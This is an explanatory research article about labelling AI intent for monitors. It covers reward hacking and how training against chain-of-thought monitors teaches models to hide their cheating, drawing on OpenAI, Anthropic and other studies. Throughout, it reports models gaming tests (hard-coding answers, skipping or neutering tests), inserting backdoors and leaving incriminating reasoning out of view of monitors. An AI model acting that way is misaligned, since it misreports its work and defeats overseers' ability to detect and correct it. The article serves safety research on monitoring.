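# Obfuscated reasoning and intent labels that do not rely on the chain of thought

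## What is an intent label, and why read it from the chain of thought?

An intent label records whether an AI model was aiming at some kind of misbehaviour during one episode. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, including the model's reasoning, actions and result. Developers use these labels to train and test monitors, which are models or classifiers that score another model's episodes for misbehaviour. The easiest way to get the labels is to read the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it acts or answers. But a model can pursue an aim without showing any sign of it in its chain of thought, which researchers call obfuscated reasoning.

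### Reasoning models and reward hacking

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, are language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. Much of that training is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt without anyone having to read it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For a coding task, the scorer typically runs the model's code against a set of tests and gives a reward if they pass.

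An automatic score is an imperfect measure of what the developer wants. Reward hacking is getting a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts the known cases into two overlapping groups. In one, the scoring rule rewards the wrong thing. In the other, the rule is reasonable, but the training environment has a bug or an omission that lets the agent (a model that takes actions, such as editing files) bypass the challenge. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model that received half-finished code and an instruction to make all the unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program) pass. In one episode that OpenAI published, an agent explicitly planned to add a few lines that would make the test runner skip every test.

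### Monitors and how to measure them

To catch reward hacking while training a reasoning model, OpenAI used a second model, GPT-4o, as a monitor. GPT-4o read the reasoning model's chain of thought and actions under a simple prompt. AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI monitors during training, evaluation and deployment, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. A developer can also train a monitor on episodes labelled "cheating" or "honest" until it predicts the labels of episodes it has not seen. Even a monitor that needs no training must be tested on labelled episodes, because otherwise nobody can tell how often it is right.

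Three figures describe how well a monitor does. Take 1,000 episodes, 100 of which involve cheating, and a monitor that flags 80 of those 100 along with 45 of the 900 honest ones. Its recall, the share of cheating episodes it catches, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of honest episodes it flags by mistake, is 45 out of 900, or 5%. (Honest episodes are so much more common here that over a third of the 125 alarms are still false.)

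Recall and the false positive rate both depend on the threshold, the score at which the monitor raises an alarm. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the chance that a randomly picked cheating episode scores higher than a randomly picked honest one. Suppose two cheating episodes score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The cheating episode scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

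All of these figures take the labels for the truth, so it matters a good deal what the labels record.

### Act, outcome and intent

Suppose a coding agent has to write a function that counts the days between two dates, and it can see the three tests the scorer will run. The agent submits a program with three lines of the form "if the dates are 1 March 2024 and 1 March 2025, return 365", one for each test, and no calendar arithmetic. All three tests pass, but the function is useless for any other pair of dates.

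Programs like this turn up in practice, and some are much larger. *SpecBench* (2026), a test suite for coding agents on long projects, describes an agent that was supposed to build a compiler but produced a 2,900-line lookup table that memorises the test inputs. To catch such programs, testers hide some tests from the agent. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, withholds a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent.

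A label on the date-counting episode could record the act, the outcome or the intent. The act is that the code contains answers copied from the tests. The outcome is that the program passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. The agent's intent in writing the table was to collect the score without solving the problem. All three labels agree in this case, which is why people switch between them without noticing, but small changes to the story would make them differ.

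Suppose the agent writes a real calendar function but treats every fourth year as a leap year, forgetting that 1900 was not one. The program passes the visible tests, none of which spans February 1900, but fails a hidden test that does. An honest bug has produced the same pattern of results as cheating. Alternatively, the agent might copy the answers but mistype one, so that a visible test fails and the cheating gets no reward. Or it might in good faith read the instruction as a request for a fixed table covering exactly the listed dates, and supply one.

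| Episode | Act: copied answers in the code? | Outcome: visible / hidden tests | Intent: a score without a solution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-coded answers | Yes | Pass / fail | Yes |
| Leap-year bug | No | Pass / fail | No |
| Mistyped table | Yes | Fail / fail | Yes |
| Misread instruction | Yes | Pass / fail | No |

Published studies label all three, often under the same name, "reward hacking". The purest outcome label is in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026). In one of its tasks, the model must answer within a word limit, but the faulty reward favours going over it. Any answer over the limit counts as a hack, even if the model just lost count.

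Labels for the act are based on what the agent wrote or touched. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, compares the numbers and strings in the agent's code changes with those in the tests. It has each match judged by hand, since a zero or a standard error message will match by chance. Transcript remarks such as "let me just make the test pass" count only as supporting evidence. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) built the evidence into the task. It gave models text games with a mock file system, hid the solution in one of the files, and flagged any episode in which the model opened that file. The flag shows with certainty that the model opened the file, but it doesn't show why.

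Studies also differ on whether to count failed cheats. *Countdown-Code* (2026) computes its hacking rate only over programs that pass the visible tests, on the ground that a program that fails them has exploited nothing. It also warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not enough to show hacking, as in the leap-year case. *Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing broken computer systems, includes failed cheats. A judge model gives each episode a suspicion score from 0 to 1. An episode is an attempt if it scores at least 0.3, an exploit if it scores at least 0.85, and a successful exploit if it also earns the reward. The attempt tier is broad, though, and includes questionable behaviour that made no difference to the result.

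The label a developer needs depends on what they will use it for. The leap-year bug calls for better tests, and the misread instruction calls for a clearer instruction. The hard-coded table is evidence that training is producing a model that looks for ways around the task, and so is the mistyped version, even though it didn't work. A monitor meant to catch that tendency has to learn from intent labels.

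### A definition of intent that can do without an inner life

It is unclear whether the last column of the table means anything when the agent is software. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) offers one answer. It defines intention by a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had things been different. Roughly, an agent intends a result of its action if it would not have acted had the action made no difference to that result. The paper distinguishes this from intending the action itself. If a surgeon operates on a patient with lung cancer and the patient dies, the surgeon intended the operation but not the death.

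*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to AI systems and illustrates it with two everyday examples. Alice waters her plants, and they grow. She would not water them if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them with the intention of making them grow. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so destroying it is a side effect, even if he foresees it.

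The formal version compares expected utilities, a utility being a number for how much the agent gains from a result. Write *a* for what the agent did, *a′* for something else it could have done, and *O* for a result. The agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a* if, for some *a′*,

EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a′*, with *O* fixed at the value *a* would have given it).

In words: once *O* is taken care of, some alternative is at least as good, so *O* was the reason for choosing *a*.

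Made-up numbers show how the definition applies to the date function. A pass gives the agent 10 points, writing the table takes away 1, writing a proper program takes away 4, and handing in a blank file takes away nothing. The table yields 9, the proper program 6 and the blank file 0, so the agent writes the table. If a pass were guaranteed, the blank file would yield 10, which beats the table's 9, so the agent wrote the table in order to pass. If instead the user were certain to end up with a broken function, the best alternative would still yield only 6, so the broken function, like the garage fire, was not intended. For the agent that misread the instruction, the 10 points come from supplying the requested table, and a pass is worth nothing. The table would then remain the best choice even if a pass were guaranteed, so by the definition this agent did not intend to obtain the score.

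An agent that writes an honest program purely for the score also intends to pass, so an intent label for reward hacking has to record whether the agent took a shortcut because it would earn the score. Even this definition leaves out whether the agent had any sign that the shortcut was unwelcome. OpenAI's instruction to make all the tests pass could invite a shortcut if read literally. When Roth and colleagues told models outright that hacking was forbidden, hacking became rarer in all five models they tried but did not stop, which suggests that vague instructions account for some of the hacking but not all of it.

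Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner refined the simple rule because it fails when an agent has several sufficient reasons. Suppose a man plants a bomb to kill two relatives and would have planted it to kill either one alone. If the bomb's effect on one is removed, he still plants it to kill the other, so under the simple rule he intended neither death, which is absurd. The full definition therefore uses the smallest set of results that, fixed together, removes the reason to act. It also makes the answer depend on which results the analyst lists separately. If the analyst of the date function has one entry for "the task succeeds", covering both the test score and a working program, the definition gives the same answer for the cheat and the honest programmer.

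### The objection that this over-reads language models

Many researchers distrust claims about what a model intends. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) compare research on scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that developers do not want) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, ran few controls and read human meanings into what the animals did. Summerfield and colleagues argue that scheming research has similar problems. One of their examples is a study of models playing chess against a strong engine. They accept that OpenAI's o3 cheated, since it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games. But the study's definition of a hack also included moves that were merely unexpected, on the theory that an agent making one on purpose may want to confuse the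 engine, though the agent may also just be playing badly.

They also question whose intention it would be, since a language model can play many characters. An actor's convincing performance as a gangster doesn't show that the actor wants to commit crimes. Philosophers have not settled the dispute. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the debate, accepts "as-if" descriptions of a system's goals but keeps them separate from claims about what underlies them.

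Ward and colleagues answer the first worry with a second, purely behavioural definition, which drops the agent's beliefs and utilities. If the agent acts differently when the result is held fixed, the result was among its reasons. They prove that the two definitions agree for an agent that always takes the best available action, however its situation is changed, and that switches actions only when the new one is strictly better. The behavioural definition involves no claim about experience or inner speech, and comparing changed and unchanged conditions is the kind of control that Summerfield and colleagues ask for.

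Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers a very broad range of systems. A thermostat that stops heating when the sun has warmed the room would count as intending to warm it. They argue that the definition fits a system better the more it behaves like a rational agent, and say it is unclear how far language models do. The change used to test for intent must also leave everything else the same. Telling the date-counting agent that the scorer will use new dates removes the reason to cheat, but it may also correct an honest misreading of the task. In that case, an agent that was cheating and one that had misread the task would both drop the table. Promising full marks whatever the agent submits is a cleaner change.

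The actor argument weakens intent labels less than it weakens claims about scheming, because a label covers one episode. If the character the model is playing hard-codes the answers to raise the score, the monitor should flag the episode, regardless of what, if anything, is behind the character.

### Why read the reasoning

Applying the counterfactual definition directly requires rerunning the model in an altered situation at least once for each episode in doubt. Ward and colleagues could do this for a few demonstrations, but someone labelling thousands of episodes will look for a shortcut. The obvious one is to assign a trace label, which is an intent label based on reading what the model wrote while it was deciding.

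*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for relying on the reasoning. It is a position paper by researchers at institutions including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a model's misbehaviour from the available evidence. The paper gives two reasons to expect monitorability from a chain of thought.

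One reason is that models need the chain of thought for complicated reasoning. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information up through a fixed stack of layers for each word or word-fragment they write. Results from near the top of the stack can get back to the bottom only as text that the model writes and then reads. A calculation with more successive steps than the stack can hold therefore has to go through the chain of thought, which serves as working memory. Because models learn from human writing, they mostly use words there in their ordinary senses, and people can follow the reasoning. So if a harmful plan is complicated enough, some of the thinking behind it should appear in the chain of thought, though Korbak and colleagues caution that the incriminating part may not.

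The other is propensity, the tendency of models to think out loud even when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" before doing so. They trace this to how developers train reasoning models. When the reward depends only on the final result, training doesn't directly push the chain of thought to look acceptable, so it can contain an aim that would be penalised in an answer. In a later talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) adds that models have trouble suppressing information in their reasoning even when told to.

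Measurements so far favour reading the chain of thought. OpenAI ran two monitors over the same training run, one of which was given only the agent's actions and the other its reasoning as well. The monitor with the reasoning caught far more of the hacking and missed almost nothing that the actions-only monitor caught. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a broader set of evaluations, also found that monitors did better with access to the reasoning than with actions alone, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. It rates leading models as generally, though not perfectly, monitorable.

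Korbak and colleagues admit that it is unclear how much of this success comes from necessity and how much from propensity, and the difference matters for intent labels. A model can copy three answers out of a test file without writing down why, because the task takes hardly any thought. The argument from working memory therefore doesn't guarantee that the date-counting agent will reveal its intent, and a trace label on that episode depends on the model's tendency to state its intentions. Korbak and colleagues describe monitoring that relies on this tendency as "not generally robust", and OpenAI found that penalising a model for such statements can teach it to leave them out and keep cheating.

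## What happens when a model is trained against a monitor that reads its reasoning?

OpenAI's GPT-4o monitor was good at recognising reward hacking in an agent's chain of thought. OpenAI therefore tried to train the hacking away by lowering the agent's reward whenever the monitor flagged it. This removed some of the hacking, but the monitor missed nearly all of the rest because the agent kept cheating without writing that it would.

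### OpenAI's coding agents

While OpenAI was training a frontier model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini, the model found two hacks that worked in almost every coding environment. The hacking rate rose sharply after each discovery and fell only after staff noticed the hack and fixed the bug that allowed it. OpenAI expects reading the chain of thought to help monitors more as agents' work gets more complicated, because a planted bug is hard to find in 10,000 lines of new code but easy to find if the agent's chain of thought mentions it.

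METR (2025), however, reports that in MALT, a dataset of agent transcripts, the reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking, although it was essential for detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). METR suspects this is because an attempted hack has to appear in the agent's code, whereas sandbagging often leaves no sign in the output. It also warns that many of MALT's examples came from agents prompted to misbehave, and that these are often obvious. Figures in *A False Average* (2026) could reconcile the two results. In that study, the agent's command revealed about 77% of the hacks. In the rest, the command looked legitimate, and a monitor that saw only actions missed the hack. The value of the chain of thought would then depend on how many of an agent's hacks look like ordinary work. Those are also the episodes in which a trace label has the least other evidence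 to support it.

OpenAI compared an agent that lost reward whenever it triggered the monitor with a baseline agent that had no such penalty. In these runs, the monitor read only the chain of thought, not the actions, so that OpenAI could isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI then charted how often each agent solved the task without cheating, cheated and was caught by the monitor, or cheated without being caught.

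The penalised agent solved more tasks honestly than the baseline agent and cheated less. OpenAI reports that light pressure of this kind can make models both more capable and better behaved. But the penalised agent still learned to cheat, and the monitor could detect almost none of the cheating. OpenAI adds that a developer would find it hard to tell when a model starts hiding its intent, and advises against putting strong pressure on the reasoning of frontier models.

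OpenAI published an episode from each agent. The baseline agent openly planned to skip every test. The penalised agent's reasoning gave no clear warning of a hack, but the agent replaced the check inside a test with a line that does nothing, so the test passes whatever the program does. The cheating is plain from the edit, and OpenAI points out that a hack like this could succeed only because the monitor was not shown the actions. The experiment is therefore more informative about how a penalty affects the chain of thought, and any label read from it, than about whether a monitor with access to everything would have been fooled.

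### The arithmetic of hiding

The reward in the penalised runs had two parts:

*R* = *R*_task(actions) + *R*_reasoning(chain of thought).

The task term rewards the agent for passing the tests, however it does so. The reasoning term reduces the reward if the monitor finds a plan to cheat in the chain of thought. Neither term measures whether the agent had such a plan.

Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for passing the tests and loses 0.8 if the monitor raises an alarm. An honest attempt passes only 30% of the time, while a hack always passes. The monitor flags every stated plan to hack and raises no false alarms.

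| Behaviour | Task term | Reasoning term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and states the plan | 1 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Tries honestly | 0.3 on average | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cheats without stating the plan | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To avoid the penalty, an agent that cheats openly must either solve the problem, which it usually can't do, or leave out the few sentences of reasoning that reveal the cheating. If the hack takes hardly any thought, leaving them out doesn't lower the task term of its reward.

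Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm, illustrates how a model can learn to cheat without mentioning it. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm makes each attempt more or less likely depending on how far its reward is above or below the group's average. In a group of 16 attempts, the model might cheat openly ten times, try honestly five times and once, by chance, cheat without mentioning it. If the average reward is about 0.28, with the open cheats 0.08 below it, the honest attempts 0.02 above it on average and the silent cheat 0.72 above it, the algorithm reinforces the silent cheat most strongly by far.

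After many such rounds, once 14 of the 16 attempts are silent cheats, the average reward is about 0.91, so an honest attempt that scores 0.3 is now well below average. Training then removes the honest work that the penalty had encouraged at the start. This can happen without the model knowing about the monitor or planning to deceive it, because some attempts happen to leave out the plan to cheat and the algorithm reinforces attempts that get high rewards.

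If the sample contains no silent cheating, the algorithm compares only open cheating, at 0.2, with honest work, at 0.3, and favours honest work. That could be why a penalty helps at first, or when it is applied lightly. Adjusting the size of the penalty doesn't easily solve the problem, however. With these numbers, honest work scores higher than open cheating only if the penalty for an alarm is more than 0.7. An agent that cheats silently avoids that whole penalty, so a penalty large enough to deter open cheating also creates a large incentive to hide it.

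Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found this trade-off when they trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on coding problems where it could overwrite the tests. They varied how the monitor affected training. Monitors with more influence suppressed more hacking, but the model also learned to evade them more often. The model wrote no chain of thought in these experiments, so the monitors judged its answers or its internal states, but the incentives are the same as with a monitor that reads reasoning.

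Wong and colleagues also calculated the expected rewards for hacking and for honest attempts under a monitor that is right 90% of the time. A hack earned 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earned about 1.25, even though only around 35% of honest attempts succeeded and the monitor wrongly penalised a tenth of those. Training should therefore favour honest attempts. To test this, they simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, which left the model no pattern to exploit. Simulated monitors with 90% and even 70% accuracy did as well as or better than real ones that had scored the same or higher before training. With real monitors, most runs still ended in hacking. A real monitor's mistakes follow patterns, so its accuracy falls below the level measured before training as the model drifts towards the hacks it misses.

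### Counting what the monitor misses

To show that a model still cheats after the monitor stops flagging it, a developer needs a measure of cheating that isn't part of the reward. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes hidden tests. If the model keeps hacking while its reasoning looks innocent, its score on the visible tests should keep rising and its score on the hidden tests should fall, while the monitor flags less and less cheating.

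*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model wrote short Python programs. It saw two tests for each problem, and the task reward depended only on those. The researchers held back a third test and counted a program as a hack if it passed the two visible tests but failed the hidden one. The monitor, a separate copy of the original model, read the problem and the chain of thought, and the reward was higher when the monitor judged the solution genuine.

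The model hacked less for roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. Then it went back to hacking, and the monitor no longer detected it. This matches the order the arithmetic predicts, in which honest work becomes more common until cheating that doesn't show in the reasoning occurs often enough for training to reinforce it.

To make hacking likely, Anwar and colleagues first fine-tuned the model lightly on examples of test hacking, so that it would try both hacks and general solutions. Their count also includes some unintentional bugs, such as the leap-year one, but bugs alone are unlikely to explain why the count fell and then rose again just as the monitor was losing accuracy.

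They repeated the test on two other tasks. In the first, the model solved hard maths problems, and a faulty checker accepted any negative number as correct. In the second, it translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and the reward required only that the translation compile, so even a trivially true statement earned it. On both tasks, the model's reasoning stopped revealing the hack even without a monitor in the reward. Adding the monitor slowed the spread of hacking but made the reasoning even less informative. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* also found that reasoning often fails to reveal hacks even when nobody grades it, with a monitor flagging only 18% of hacking episodes on average.

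### When the two terms conflict

Many rewards on the chain of thought do no such damage. Max Kaufmann, David Lindner, Roland Zimmermann and Rohin Shah (2026) have proposed a way to predict which ones will. In their account, a reward on the chain of thought changes which words the model writes there, whereas a reward on the output changes the computation, because the model has to do whatever work the output requires. They predict damage when the words that earn the first reward can't describe the computation that earns the second.

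Kaufmann and colleagues call such a pair of rewards "in conflict". Their main example is a coding agent that is rewarded for passing tests and penalised for writing about cheating. If the developer instead rewarded the agent for reasoning in capital letters, the two rewards would be "orthogonal", because the agent could describe its hack in capitals and earn both. The rewards are "aligned" if reasoning that scores well also leads to better answers, as when a developer rewards sound steps in a derivation. The researchers expect monitorability to fall when the rewards are in conflict, stay the same when they are orthogonal and improve when they are aligned.

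Kaufmann and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In one, the model inserted a backdoor (a hidden flaw that someone can exploit later) into code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model had to track a series of coin flips and give the final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. A conflict can come from a reward that has nothing to do with misbehaviour. In the coin task, a penalty on length led the model to abbreviate its reasoning until a reader could no longer be sure what it was tracking. In both tasks, monitorability collapsed under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. Conflicting rewards were also much harder to train on. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to a strong initial tendency to reason openly, and think it may explain why some earlier experiments produced no hiding.

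Real training tasks are harder to sort this way than the examples suggest. The agent in the previous section had to count the days between two dates. If it can write a proper calendar function, an honest plan earns full marks from both the tests and the monitor, so the two terms don't conflict. If it can't, only hard-coded answers pass the tests, and the terms do conflict. The classification therefore depends on what the model can do, which varies between tasks and changes during training. It also depends on whether the tests have a flaw to exploit, and a developer who knew about the flaws would fix them. The results of Wong and colleagues fit this reading, since adding easier problems to the training mix reduced hacking both with and without a monitor.

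A developer can also add a reward that works against hiding. Anwar and colleagues added a third term that pays the model when its reasoning helps to predict its output. For a task *x*, a chain of thought *z* and an output *o*, the term is based on

log *p*(*o* | *z*, *x*) − log [average of *p*(*o* | *z′*, *x*) over the chains of thought *z′* in the group].

Suppose the model would write a certain hacked program with probability 0.8 after its own reasoning. If it would also write that program with probability 0.8 after any of the other chains of thought in the group, a reader learns nothing from the reasoning about which program will follow, and the term is zero. If the average over the group is 0.2, the term is log 4, or about 1.4. The calculation needs no labels because it doesn't depend on whether the output was a hack.

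With this term in the reward, the model gradually stopped hacking on the Python problems and never started on the maths problems, even though the monitor still counted towards the reward. By the end of training, the monitor was right 89% of the time on Python and 99% on maths. In the Lean task, hacking became less common but persisted, and the monitor was right only 51% of the time, about as often as a coin toss would be.

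Anwar and colleagues also prove that a monitor can benefit from a model's reasoning only if the reasoning is linked to the output, but that this link doesn't guarantee any benefit. For example, a chain of thought could predict almost everything about a program and still omit that the answers came from the tests. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea as a separate stage after training, and recovers most or all of the lost monitorability in three models with deliberately degraded reasoning.

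### An attempt to train subtle reasoning

*Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models* (Anthropic, 2025) is the best-known evidence that it is hard for models to hide harmful reasoning from a monitor. Anthropic tested whether a model could use its chain of thought to work on a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. It gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 programming contest problems and told the model to write a correct solution that also contained a backdoor. Solving the problem and adding the backdoor both require thinking about code, so the harmful reasoning might blend in with the harmless reasoning.

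Anthropic trained three versions of the model. The first trained against a monitor that saw only the final code, without its comments, and the second against a monitor that read the reasoning and the code together. The third trained against both monitors and counted as caught if either flagged it. Anthropic set the thresholds so that about 1% of ordinary solutions were falsely flagged. It then measured what share of the solutions that passed the contest's tests had a working backdoor that the monitor missed, and whether that share rose when the model had more room to reason.

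Anthropic gave the model a lot of help. The prompt explained how the evaluation worked. Before reinforcement learning, Anthropic fine-tuned the model on examples of successful reasoning, rewritten to look less suspicious, and kept only those that got past a monitor. The model then faced the same monitors during reinforcement learning and in the final test.

The version trained against the code-only monitor succeeded more often with almost every doubling of its reasoning length. It discussed the backdoors at length in its reasoning, without penalty because that monitor never saw the discussion. The version trained against the reasoning monitor improved quickly with a little reasoning and then levelled off. The code-only monitor still caught its code, so the code was not subtle. Anthropic concludes that this version had learned to mislead the reasoning monitor about plainly bad code. The version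 trained against both monitors did not benefit from reasoning, and further training hardly changed that.

The post's title refers to this last result, which is encouraging for anyone who runs two separate monitors. The middle result matters more for trace labels. It agrees with OpenAI's result and extends it. OpenAI's monitor never saw the edit that gave the agent away, but Anthropic's reasoning monitor could see the evidence in the final code, and the reasoning still misled it. A monitor that saw the code without the reasoning was harder to fool.

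Anthropic also suggests that OpenAI's agents hid their intent so easily because the hacks in their environments probably gain little from extra reasoning. An agent can leave out the incriminating sentences and still carry out the hack. Devising a good backdoor takes reasoning, and a model that writes that reasoning out risks being caught. In a small side experiment, Anthropic rewarded Qwen2.5-1.5B for solving maths problems with reasoning that did not look like maths or English. The model found ways to trick a simple classifier, but it never learned reasoning that was both illegible and useful, even after ten times as much training as the trick had taken. Anthropic treats this as weaker evidence because the model was tiny and the experiment lacked proper baselines.

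On this view, what matters is how much thinking the misbehaviour itself requires, which is easy to confuse with how hard the task is. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They gave models difficult medical cases and kept those in which the model had less than a 1% chance of reaching the right diagnosis without a chain of thought. Then they compared how often the model was right with and without a particular fact about the patient. If it is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, at least a fifth of the correct answers it gave with the fact must have depended on that fact.

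By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and one of the clinical details influenced at least 24%. The models almost never mentioned either influence in their reasoning. They hadn't been penalised for mentioning them, and a diagnosis isn't a hack, but the result shows that a model can need its chain of thought to reach an answer and still leave out something that influenced the answer. Bürger and colleagues expect the chain of thought to become reliable when the monitored behaviour itself takes many consecutive steps of processing, except in models trained under direct pressure to hide it. A backdoor might take that many steps, but copying three answers from a test file almost certainly doesn't.

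Anthropic is cautious about generalizing from its result because it used several orders of magnitude less computing power than developers use to train a commercial model, tested only one kind of task, and had no good way to determine how the model used its reasoning.

### Later models

Sonnet 3.7 dates from early 2025, and later models might be better at keeping things out of their reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tests this ability with over 13,000 problems, each with an instruction about the reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or writing only in lower case. The 13 models tested followed the instruction between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time, and often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to. Larger models scored somewhat higher. Longer reasoning and further training lowered the scores. One small open model's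 score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised the scores slightly.

These results are evidence against a current model being able to hide its reasoning deliberately. They are less informative about training, because in the arithmetic above the model only has to leave out the plan occasionally by chance, without controlling its reasoning on purpose. OpenAI similarly warns that direct pressure on the chain of thought could still make models less monitorable, even if they remain bad at following instructions to control their reasoning.

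Some recent commercial models have come under that pressure by accident. OpenAI discovered that the models grading episodes in part of its reinforcement learning had access to the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's account of the mistake, which affected 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no measurable effect of the reasoning on the grades, and the model's monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also reran the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and saw no effect on the score.

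Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, agrees that serious damage is unlikely, but explains in its review what these checks could miss. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in one in a thousand of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down only in those. That would be about 1.5 in every 100,000 episodes (the review's own figure is ten times too high). The average grade would barely change, as would a score based on other kinds of misbehaviour. But commercial training runs are so large that this might still be enough to teach the model not to mention the goal. The reviewer estimates about a 3% chance that the mistake suppressed something of this kind.

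Anthropic has made the same mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research, graders could see the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that people might see such a model behave badly and, misled by its chain of thought, conclude that it hadn't meant to.

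## Do models hide intent when nobody grades their reasoning?

The simplest way to avoid teaching a model to hide its intent is to leave the chain of thought out of the reward. OpenAI has committed to putting no direct training pressure on the reasoning of its frontier models. This removes the incentive that led its coding agents to hide their intent, but the reasoning can still omit what the model is doing. Penalizing the answer can also change the reasoning, and models often leave out things that influenced them even when no one has trained them to.

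### How a penalty on the answer reaches the reasoning

After its experiment with the coding agents, OpenAI proposed training only against output monitors, which see a model's answers or actions but not its chain of thought. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this proposal on small open models in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, and the reasoning still became less informative. They call the effect feedback spillover and describe two ways it happens.

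Parametric spillover happens because the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, produce both the reasoning and the answer. Training a model to keep a subject out of its answers may therefore also keep that subject out of its reasoning.

Conditional spillover happens because the model's reasoning influences the answer it writes afterward. Suppose an agent always gets the right answer by copying it from a file it shouldn't open. It earns 1 point for being right and loses 1 point if its final message mentions the file. The message mentions the file 60% of the time when the chain of thought does, and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Chains of thought that mention the file therefore earn 0.4 points on average, and the rest earn 0.9. Training makes chains of thought that don't mention the file more common, although the scorer never reads them.

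Both effects follow from the rule that reinforcement learning uses to update a model. Write *x* for the task, *z* for the chain of thought, *o* for the output, *T* for the task reward and *P* for the (negative) penalty on the output. In its simplest form, the update after one attempt is

(*T* + *P*) × [∇ log *p*(*z* | *x*) + ∇ log *p*(*o* | *z*, *x*)].

The term ∇ log *p*(*z* | *x*) is the change in the parameters that would make this chain of thought more likely, and ∇ log *p*(*o* | *z*, *x*) is the same for the output. Multiplying out the brackets gives two products that contain the penalty. The first, *P* × ∇ log *p*(*z* | *x*), makes a chain of thought less likely if a penalised output followed it, which is conditional spillover. The second, *P* × ∇ log *p*(*o* | *z*, *x*), is the update the developer intended, but it can cause parametric spillover because it changes parameters that also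 produce the reasoning.

Drori and colleagues propose a remedy for each. Reward targeting removes the product *P* × ∇ log *p*(*z* | *x*) from the update. "Mind & face", which Daniel Kokotajlo first proposed, uses two models with no shared parameters, one to write the reasoning and the other to write the output. Neither remedy is enough alone. Without reward targeting, the model that writes the reasoning still gets more reward when its text leads to a clean output. With reward targeting but only one network, training on outputs can still change the reasoning.

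### Tasks with only one way to succeed

To show that a chain of thought hides something, a researcher has to know what the model actually did. Drori and colleagues therefore built tasks that a model could solve reliably in only one way. In one, Qwen3-8B worked on a reasoning problem in a terminal and submitted its answer to a Python script that checked it. The researchers had picked the correct answer at random, so the model had to read it in the script. In another, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose correct answers were also random, but the prompt contained a hint, such as a remark that the user's professor had given the answer. If a model keeps getting these questions right, it must be using the script or the hint, whatever it writes in its chain of thought.

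The reward combined a point for the right answer with a penalty for mentioning the shortcut in the output. In the terminal task, the researchers tried two versions of the penalty. One searched the output for the word "verifier", and the other used a language model to judge whether the output mentioned reading the checking code. They ran the same checks on the chain of thought but never included the results in the reward. All their figures are averages over ten runs.

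Spillover appeared in both tasks. The terminal agent still submitted the correct answer almost every time, but its reasoning mentioned the script less often. The question-answering model mentioned the hint much less often but still relied on it. Drori and colleagues got this result without having to adjust the tasks or penalties. Whenever the output became cleaner-looking and the task reward rose, the chain of thought also became less revealing.

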